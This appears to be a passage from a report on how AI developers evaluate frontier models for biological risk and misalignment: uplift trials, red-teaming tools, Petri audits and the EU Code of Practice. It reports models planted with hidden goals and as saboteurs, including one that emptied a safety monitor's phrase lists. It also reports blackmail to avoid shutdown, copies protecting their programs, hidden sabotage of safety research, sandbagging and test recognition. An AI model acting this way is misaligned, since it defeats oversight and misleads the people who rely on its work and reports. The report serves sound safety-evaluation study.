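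A shortage of staff may explain some of the engineers' use of Claude Code for debugging, because few people know the tests well enough to repair them, and new employees could hardly have learned the code just before a launch. With another month, though, the same engineers could have examined the model's changes much more carefully. They would probably have used Claude Code even without competitors because it is useful, so competition more likely affected how closely they checked its work.

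The outcome differed by activity. Opus 4.6 replaced some human debugging, and a Claude-based analysis replaced some reading of transcripts. Both saved time, but people may not have fully understood every change to the tests. In the ruling on AI research, human judgment replaced automated tests, although Anthropic used very little of it. Outside testing continued, but the testing periods were so short that Apollo could not give an assessment.

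## Biological risk: expert judgment and trials with human participants

Anthropic also went back to relying more on human judgment in biology because tests had become saturated, and this work has taken far more of people's time than its survey of 16 employees. The company wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so developers use substitutes, and the more realistic ones cost more.

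### From question sets to live exercises

The cheapest substitute is a set of questions with known answers, because running it on another model takes only compute. Experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with questions that include images. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, scored 56%. The test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability in a model that scores so far above the experts. The score doesn't prove that the model has such an ability either, because answering questions is much easier than completing months of laboratory work.

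In longer automated tests, a model plans a whole process and earns points for each step it covers. On one of these, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the less capable Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points. By September, Anthropic was planning to retire another automated test because it doubted that designs with passing scores would work in reality.

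In expert red-teaming, specialists develop a dangerous scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. This takes hours of each specialist's time for every new model. A tabletop exercise is a longer version, in which teams plan a project on paper and independent experts grade the plans. For Mythos 5, six teams of two worked for 16 hours. That is 192 hours of skilled labor, or about $77,000 at $400 an hour, not counting the grading.

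An uplift trial adds a comparison group, so it needs more people. If the participants must do the work in a laboratory, the trial also needs equipment, safety training and weeks of everyone's time.

### How an uplift trial works

The organizers decide whose abilities they want to measure and recruit similar people, for example students with little laboratory experience. They randomly assign each person to either a group that may use the model and the internet or a control group that may use only the internet. Both groups get the same task, which requires some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon but produces something harmless. Graders then judge the results without knowing which group each person was in.

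The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so organizers calculate its statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. If a share $p_0$ of the control group and a share $p_1$ of the model group would succeed, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

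The two $z$ values depend on how much risk of error the organizers accept. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement, $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2$ is about 8.6. The difference between the success rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research organization Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus. The organizers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

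The 77 people in the model group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The 76 in the control group could use search engines and videos, but the organizers blocked their access to AI. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before passing them to the graders.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the main measure of success. This is no evidence of uplift. The model group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4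 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. This helps explain how models can beat experts on a written test but give beginners little help in the laboratory.

The trial had much less statistical power than its organizers had planned. They expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. But the tasks were far harder than expected, and the control group's success rate was 6.6%. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 350 people per group by the same formula. At 156 hours each, 700 people would need about 109,000 hours, compared with the 24,000 hours that Active Site scheduled.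 Hong and colleagues put the trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at 36%, so the trial can't rule out a considerable benefit from the models.

Most of those hours came from novices, whose time costs less than experts' time. For a developer preparing a launch, the eight weeks would be the bigger obstacle.

### Eight weeks is longer than the gap between models

The models available to participants changed during the trial, so the results reflect a mixture of models. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, almost 34 weeks after the first session.

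Releases were more frequent in 2026. These are the dates on Anthropic's system cards and announcements:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 48 |

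Active Site's trial took 57 days from the first session to the last, longer than any of these gaps. If a similar trial of Fable 5 had started on the day of its release, Anthropic would have released two more models before the last session. On the same timetable, the results would appear around February 1, 2027, after the release of all the other models in the table.

The comparison is less discouraging if only the Fable models need such a trial. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed 69 days later. Eight weeks of laboratory work would fit into either gap, but with little time for recruiting and analysis. The results would still come too late to affect the tested model's release. They could only help determine whether its safeguards should change or what to expect from the next model.

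### Anthropic's trials on paper

Developers can get results before a launch if participants write plans instead of carrying them out. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports two such trials in biology. Two months later, Anthropic ran one trial in chemistry and one in biology for Fable 5. The participants used an early version of the model that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

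In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. They worked separately, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reported that the model provided "significant uplift" over the control group but didn't give either group's scores. Ten people can be enough to detect a very large effect. If all seven chemists with the model had outscored all three without it, the probability of that ranking by chance alone would be 1 in 120. With a less clear-cut result, a control group of three would allow only a very weak comparison.

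The biology trial had five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational expertise and a skilled user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls this exercise an uplift trial but mentions no control group. Without one, the teams' reports show only how useful they thought the model was, and participants in the laboratory trial found a model's usefulness hard to judge. Over the eight weeks of that trial, the model users became less convinced that the model had helped them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have.

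### The ruling on novel weapons

Anthropic's policy distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats its recent frontier models as having reached CB-1. The higher level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

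Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered the model close to the threshold and thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from the tabletop exercise, in which teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a biologist without that background. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team. The teams spent two working days on their plans, which graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

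Six teams are too few to show that the model made specialist knowledge unnecessary. If expertise had made no difference, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, and a modest advantage for specialists could easily have gone unnoticed. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved.

However, experts also found that Mythos 5 rarely had new ideas and often made overoptimistic plans. The model sometimes noticed a flaw in a request and carried it out anyway. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses kept the model from qualifying as CB-2. It also acknowledged that nobody had tested the model's designs in a laboratory to see whether they would work. Overall, it concluded that the risk from novel weapons was low but higher than for any previous model, "with significant uncertainty".

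Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that block advanced biological research, and offered the unfiltered abilities only to vetted users. These safeguards did not depend entirely on the ruling, so an error in it would matter less. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from this example that developers should define warning levels below the main threshold, because they already make many decisions below it.

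Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0. With so few raters, replacing one person could change the result considerably.

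Anthropic repeated the tabletop exercise with five teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The reversal since June is to be expected with such small groups if specialists have at most a modest advantage. Anthropic was also somewhat less confident in the expert ratings because its red-teamers used a version without safety training, which may have had worse judgment than the finished model.

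Anthropic doesn't describe a separate uplift trial with a control group among its human tests of Mythos 5.1. It says in the system card that it may omit such trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capabilities, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable than Mythos 5, so the omission is defensible. But if Anthropic skipped the trial for many small improvements in a row, the last trial would have tested a much weaker model than the one in use.

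Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed its definition of the novel-weapons threshold before August. The change doesn't explain why Mythos 5.1 stayed below the threshold, because the system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 define it in nearly the same words.

Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 either, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design, the company behind the tabletop exercises, among the outside testers.

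### Formal tests and impressions

Critics mostly accept these rulings but dislike how Anthropic makes them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but wants to know what result would have met that threshold and doubts that the method would identify a dangerous model in advance.

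The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Twenty-seven of the 32 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no plan from any exercise so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model looks indispensable by the first measure but inadequate by the second, and without a rule set beforehand, Anthropic has to decide which matters more.

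The graded exercises have written scoring rules and are more formal than the staff survey for Opus 4.6, so calling them "vibes" is a little unfair. But Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic has no rule for which results would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic could fix this without hiring more experts by announcing such a rule before each exercise.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September determination, found the conclusion probably right but too dependent on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts. They also wanted new automated tests, because slow exercises with human participants may become impractical as models improve faster. They knew of no new automated test for novel weapons since May 28.

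Some of the existing automated tests could be improved cheaply. One test asks for the design of genetic sequences, and the reviewers estimated that human participants had received two to ten times the resources that the model got. The model was allowed a million tokens (the units of text that models process), which cost about $50. Ten million tokens would cost about $500, slightly more than the $400 price of an hour of expert work. If the model scored much higher with ten million tokens, Anthropic would learn that its test had understated the danger.

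The most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the ruling on biological risk, although outside testers had examined other risks. For Mythos 5, a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte had also tested the biological abilities. The reviewers suggested giving an outsider all the unpublished evidence, as Anthropic had already done when the biosecurity organization SecureBio assessed one of the company's Risk Reports. That would take less labor than repeating the tests, but someone who only reads the evidence can't discover what the original experts overlooked.

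### ARES and the time of red-teamers

Automation can also help a developer's existing experts do more. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System (ARES), which the British AI company Faculty built with SecureBio. Human red-teamers sometimes have as little as ten hours to explore an entire area of misuse, so they can follow only a few conversations in depth.

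With ARES, an expert chooses a topic and one part of the system writes opening questions about it. Another part plays a malicious user in a conversation with the model under test. A third scores each conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail and how readily the model helped. The system uses the highest-scoring conversations to write the next round of questions. At any point, the expert can open a conversation and take over from the simulated user.

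Faculty evaluated ARES with seven biologists from SecureBio, who tested two openly available models in one session with ARES and in another with an ordinary chat window. They held a median of five conversations per session by hand, and generated hundreds with ARES across their sessions. The experts generally rated the models as more dangerous after using ARES, but only the increase in the willingness rating was consistently significant. Having more conversations makes it more likely that at least one looks alarming, so part of the increase may come from the testing method.

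The experts had mixed trust in the automatic scores and still preferred to work by hand on creative or subtle questions. The scores matter because a red-teamer may have only ten hours, and reading 300 conversations at five minutes each would take 25. A dangerous conversation with a low score would probably go unread. Clarke acknowledges that the scores need better calibration against expert judgment and that Faculty has yet to establish how well ARES works on models with strong safeguards. So far, ARES has automated much of the questioning, but experts still interpret the answers.

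### Other developers

OpenAI ran an early trial of written planning in 2024, one of several that Hong and colleagues cite. It has recently also run tests in which the model works alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another that simulates laboratory work on harmless organisms. The prediction test still uses expert labor, because scientists had to do the 21 experiments first, but OpenAI can run it on each new model for the price of compute. Both tests measure what a model can do, but not how much it would help a person.

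Competing developers have also jointly funded trials with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, was one funder of the Active Site trial, and its AI Safety Fund paid for ARES. A trial that covers several companies' models and delays none of their launches does not put any company at a competitive disadvantage.

### Mostly kept, with fewer controlled trials

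Anthropic has kept expert judgment central to its decisions about biological risk, and the tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.2 had more participants than the earlier ones. This is the clearest counterexample so far to the prediction that developers will abandon safety work that depends on expert labor. Anthropic had a strong reason to pay for human evaluation because the automated tests were no longer informative and a mistake about a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets qualifications for evaluators, may have added a legal reason.

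Controlled trials have fared worse. Anthropic appears to have cut back on them between June and September, and the only large laboratory trial took place outside any developer's release process. Anthropic said it expected little benefit from them for a model that doesn't push the frontier, and no evidence connects the decision to a particular rival. But competition can favor the shorter method without anyone cutting a budget, because an eight-week trial doesn't fit into a launch schedule the way a 16-hour exercise does. Only the trial, however, shows what people can do when they have to carry out the plan.

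## Automated alignment audits with Petri

Models now do much of the work in alignment audits, though they have taken over little of the expert work in biology. Researchers used to do these audits mostly by hand, by talking to the model being audited, looking through its training data and reading a lot of its output.

### Four teams and a hidden goal

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the auditors may have missed something. Researchers at Anthropic therefore proposed auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and other people try to find it.

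Marks and colleagues (2025) described the first such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the scoring models used in its training, even by exploiting those models' errors, and to keep this goal secret. Four teams that did not know the goal had three days to look for it. The three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence, but outside testers often get little more access than that team had.

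The game takes a lot of expert time, and paying more does not solve all of its problems. An auditor cannot play twice with the same model, because they would already know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough of them for a statistically meaningful comparison of methods.

### Agents in the same game

For these reasons, Anthropic's researchers built AI agents to do the auditing, which they described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). They also worried that people without such help could not keep up as AI development accelerated.

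One agent investigated the model from the human game by chatting with it, searching its training data and using tools to examine its internal workings. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

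More compute clearly helped, but less than it might have. If attempts were independent and someone could always recognize the right answer, four of them would be enough to reach

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 43\%.$$

"Many" copies presumably means more than four. The copies therefore probably repeated one another's mistakes, or the combining step overlooked some correct answers.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviors that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

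These success rates may not carry over to other models. The researchers developed the first agent on the same game they used to test it, and planted behaviors may differ from those that arise by accident. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, which gives researchers 56 more models with hidden behaviors to practice on.

The third agent also found behaviors in real models, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations with Claude 4 tended to drift into. Few people would have thought to include this state on a list of harms. Automated search can therefore find unexpected behavior when its instructions are open-ended, although someone still has to decide whether the behavior matters.

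### Two hours with three saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a person working with an automated auditor. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

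He classified all five correctly. In one of the incriminating transcripts, a model had to repair a crashing safety monitor, and its fix was to empty the lists of deceptive phrases the monitor searched for.

The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence got lost when the auditor combined thousands of them. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading transcripts with high scores for worrying behavior. At five minutes per transcript, he could have read only 24 in two hours, and all 2,100 would have taken him 175 hours.

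The harmless models in this test misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they had not trained the saboteurs to hide their intentions, and a model that did so would be harder for both the auditor and the person to catch.

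### How Petri works

In October 2025 Anthropic released a free tool for audits of this kind called Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. An audit goes as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and of what to look for. One of the built-in instructions is about whether a model will flatter a user who is having a manic episode.
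2. The auditor model turns this into a detailed situation. It invents the user, writes the target's instructions and creates imaginary tools, such as an email account.
3. The target model, which is the one under test, responds and uses the tools. The auditor makes up the tools' results and continues the conversation, by default for up to 30 turns. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
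4. The judge model reads the whole transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception and sycophancy. The current version has 38 of these, each with a scale from 1 to 10, and the judge has to cite messages that support its score.
5. The researcher compares the scores with those of other models and reads the most worrying transcripts.

The scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same list of scenarios, because a list with more temptations to lie will produce higher deception scores for the same model. *Running Audits*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, also warns that a weak judge can add enough noise to hide real differences between models. Users should discard audits in which the auditor itself failed.

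Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, and a few did so even when the supposed offense was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The transcripts showed how poor the models' judgment was, which a high score for whistleblowing would not have done.

### What an audit costs

Nobody seems to have published a dollar price for a full Petri audit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* reports that one takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend", where API spend means the fees for using the models. The auditor model usually accounts for most of the computation because it rereads the conversation and plans its next step at every turn.

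Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios on each target with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target. Just reading those at five minutes each would take a person about 30 hours and cost about $12,000 at the $400 an hour assumed earlier for experts. Holding the conversations by hand would take far longer.

The nearest published price is for a different kind of safety work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that a team of agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. That is about one eighteenth of the assumed rate for an expert, although an agent and a person do different amounts of work in an hour.

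*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives another indication of the tools' value. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, recounts an informal poll from around November 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. They evidently valued the tools highly, but they still wanted to keep at least three quarters of their staff.

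### Audits in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also runs a larger internal audit of the same type, designed for Claude. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the internal audit consisted of about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 scenarios, and a single session could contain dozens of conversations. The judge scored each session on several dozen qualities. In some sessions, the target model worked on real, isolated computers, in situations copied from Anthropic's own use of its models.

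People wrote most of those scenarios. If each took half an hour, the list took about 725 hours to write, far more than the two hours spent reading transcripts. But Anthropic can reuse a scenario for every later model, so the hours of writing per model fall with each release. This kind of work suits a fast release schedule, at least until models learn to recognize the scenarios.

Besides the internal audit, the assessment of Mythos 5 included Claude-written summaries of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. At five minutes each, a person would need 25,000 hours to read 300,000 transcripts, so nobody would otherwise have read more than a small sample. A separate automated check of Anthropic's internal use of the model found some very rare behavior. In one case, copies of Mythos 5 accidentally put in the same workspace kept shutting down one another's programs, and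 some disguised their own programs to protect them.

According to Anthropic, the whole assessment took more than a hundred hours of expert time, and people inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Even 200 hours would cost only $80,000 at $400 an hour.

Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian and the UK's AISI ran a separate set of Petri audits for the Mythos 5 system card, using auditor models from two companies and judge models from three. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly all the measures.

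### Rinehart's case for competition

Petri is the best example for the view that competition can improve safety. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), written in April for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. It quotes Leike as saying of automated audits that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Hill-climbing means making a change, measuring the result and keeping the change if the score improves.

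Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance what will be safe, so societies have to find out by trying things and correcting mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a company that stops developing models also stops learning how to make them safe. Automated audits speed up this learning by letting a team measure the effect of a change within hours.

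There is good evidence that the scores improved in 2025. By Anthropic's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better in September than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had in May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5. Leike says simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one serious problem, in which models working as agents would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

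Progress was less steady in 2026. Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic then called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, but Mythos 5.1 regressed slightly in September. A new OpenAI test measured how often a model exceeded its authorization when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the rate was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0% for Astra.

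Rinehart is probably right that rapid releases encouraged the development of these tools, since Anthropic's researchers gave the pace of AI development as a reason for building them. It is less clear that rivalry encouraged it. Anthropic gave Petri away to its competitors, and it had earlier used similar tools in a joint exercise with OpenAI. A company that wanted an advantage over its rivals might have kept the tools to itself, although Anthropic also benefits when a public test ranks its models near the top.

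The example of xAI also weakens the argument. Rinehart says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made progress while xAI was "a different story altogether". All four companies were in the same race, so competition alone cannot have produced the improvement. The choices and beliefs of the people at each company must have mattered too.

Falling scores also don't show whether models are safe enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. Petri can't settle whether he is right, because its scores compare models and don't estimate the probability of a disaster. Rinehart himself cautions that scores may not keep falling for much more capable models.

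### Training to a score

A measure usually becomes less reliable when people try to improve their scores on it. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and an audit can detect 80 of them. If the developer trains away all 80, the model is better, but the next audit finds nothing even though 20 bad habits remain.

Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios of its audits out of training, except where it says otherwise. There is also some evidence that improvements carry over to other tests. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehavior and outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours. Its best methods also worked on tests withheld from it and on Petri. They are therefore less likely to have merely taught models to pass particular tests, although all of these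 tests could miss the same problem.

One such problem may be that models try to look successful instead of being successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that a lot of current models' behavior fits this description and points to serious problems, even though the models probably have no coherent plan to cause harm. When Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5's training, it also saw that the model sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Such habits can continue while scores for more dramatic misbehavior, such as blackmail, fall to nearly zero.

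Leike accepts that hill-climbing has limits. People can still read and understand what current models do, so they can check whether a better score reflects better behavior. He expects checking to become much harder when models are so capable that people no longer understand their actions, and he considers that problem unsolved.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. This made Apollo's tests of Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret, and Petri has the same problem. For Petri 2.0, researchers rewrote implausible scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor revise anything unrealistic. Together, these changes reduced how often target Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%.

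The more realistic scenarios also had a drawback. Opportunities for misbehavior came later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some models didn't notice them. Those models' lower scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative therefore don't necessarily mean that they had become more cautious.

Models that mention tests less often can still recognize them. AISI tried new methods for making its tests of Mythos 5 realistic, and in the main experiment the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. But in a paired comparison like the one AISI had used with Opus 4.6, it told the real conversation from an imitation 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7. Transformer raised a similar concern about GPT-6 Astra, which says less in its written reasoning than earlier models did and so may suspect tests more often than it mentions.

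How much a model's awareness of being tested matters is uncertain. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became both less suspicious and better behaved. If it had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, one would expect its behavior to get worse. Anthropic also altered Mythos 5's internal activity to make it less aware of tests, and its behavior did not change dramatically.

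Sometimes a model behaves worse because it recognizes a simulation. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending machine business in competition with other models. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but did it anyway. At one point it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers weren't real. Scores from simulated tests may therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model is.

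### Claude as auditor and judge

In the main audit of Mythos 5, the auditors were Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself, and the judge was Mythos Preview. All three are Claude models, so they may share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn. The two auditors generally agreed, but similar models are likely to agree whether or not they are right.

The Petri audits by Meridian and AISI are a better check, because GPT-5.5 was one of the auditors and models from OpenAI and Google were among the judges. This makes it less likely that Claude's good results come mainly from Claude models favoring other Claude models. The audits can't rule out a weakness that all the companies' models share, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text.

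AISI's own test gave a less favorable result. It placed Mythos 5 partway through a task in which the model had apparently begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8, and often concealed this with reasoning that did not match its actions. Anthropic's audit had also found Mythos 5 more susceptible to this kind of setup, but its overall misbehavior score was still close to that of Opus 4.8. Averaging across behaviors can hide a large change in one of them, just as averaging hid two of the three saboteurs.

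Deliberate underperformance would be harder to catch than shared blind spots. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Search replaced, interpretation kept

Models now do most of the searching that people used to do in alignment audits, so audits cover much more behavior. People still write most of Anthropic's scenarios, read the transcripts that the judge ranks as most worrying, and decide what the results mean. Anthropic has not published comparable figures for its earlier audits, so outsiders can't tell whether the total hours of human work have fallen.

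Human reading of transcripts is the part of an audit that developers are most likely to cut back. Leike wrote in January that Claude was already doing most of the transcript reading in alignment research. Yet Bowman's two hours of reading in the sabotage game would have cost only $800 at the assumed rate, and without them the audit would have missed two of the three saboteurs. The price and the delay give a company little reason to skip that work. A company is more likely to skip it because the average scores look good and nobody thinks the transcripts are worth opening.

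## The EU Code of Practice: required time, staff and outside evaluators

Developers that sell their most advanced models in the EU have a legal reason to keep people involved in testing, even when automated scores look good. The EU's AI Act requires them to evaluate these models and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The separate Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) explains what that involves, including how long testers should have and when developers must bring in outside evaluators.

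### Legal force

The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. Independent experts had spent nine months drafting its chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single calculations) poses such risk. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations.

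Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty. However, the official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

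Those duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the office can have a model withdrawn from the market but prefers to start with technical discussions.

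The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so a fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The maximum fine of 3% would be about $1 billion on that amount, nearly four times the $259 million estimated earlier for holding a model back for 28 days. But a company bears the cost of a delay with every major release, and it would pay the full fine only if the AI Office caught it skipping the tests and imposed the maximum. If skipping the tests saved $259 million, the expected cost of a maximum fine would exceed the saving only if the chance of that fine were above about 26%.

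A developer could also release a model outside Europe first and delay only the European release. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the new revenue, the delay would cost about $52 million. The model would then be in use in most of the world before testing ended.

### Qualified people and 20 business days

The rules on testing are in the Code's third appendix, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Appendix 3.4 covers a developer's own testers as well as outsiders. A testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and the Code gives examples of suitable qualifications:

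- a PhD, recognized publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The team must also get adequate access to the model, including a version with few or no safeguards where appropriate. The team needs enough information, computing power, engineering support and staff.

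The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for model evaluations, calling it "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The wording makes this a guideline rather than a strict minimum. The period must cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults in them, running them and analyzing the results. Apollo Research mainly lacked time for the analysis when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

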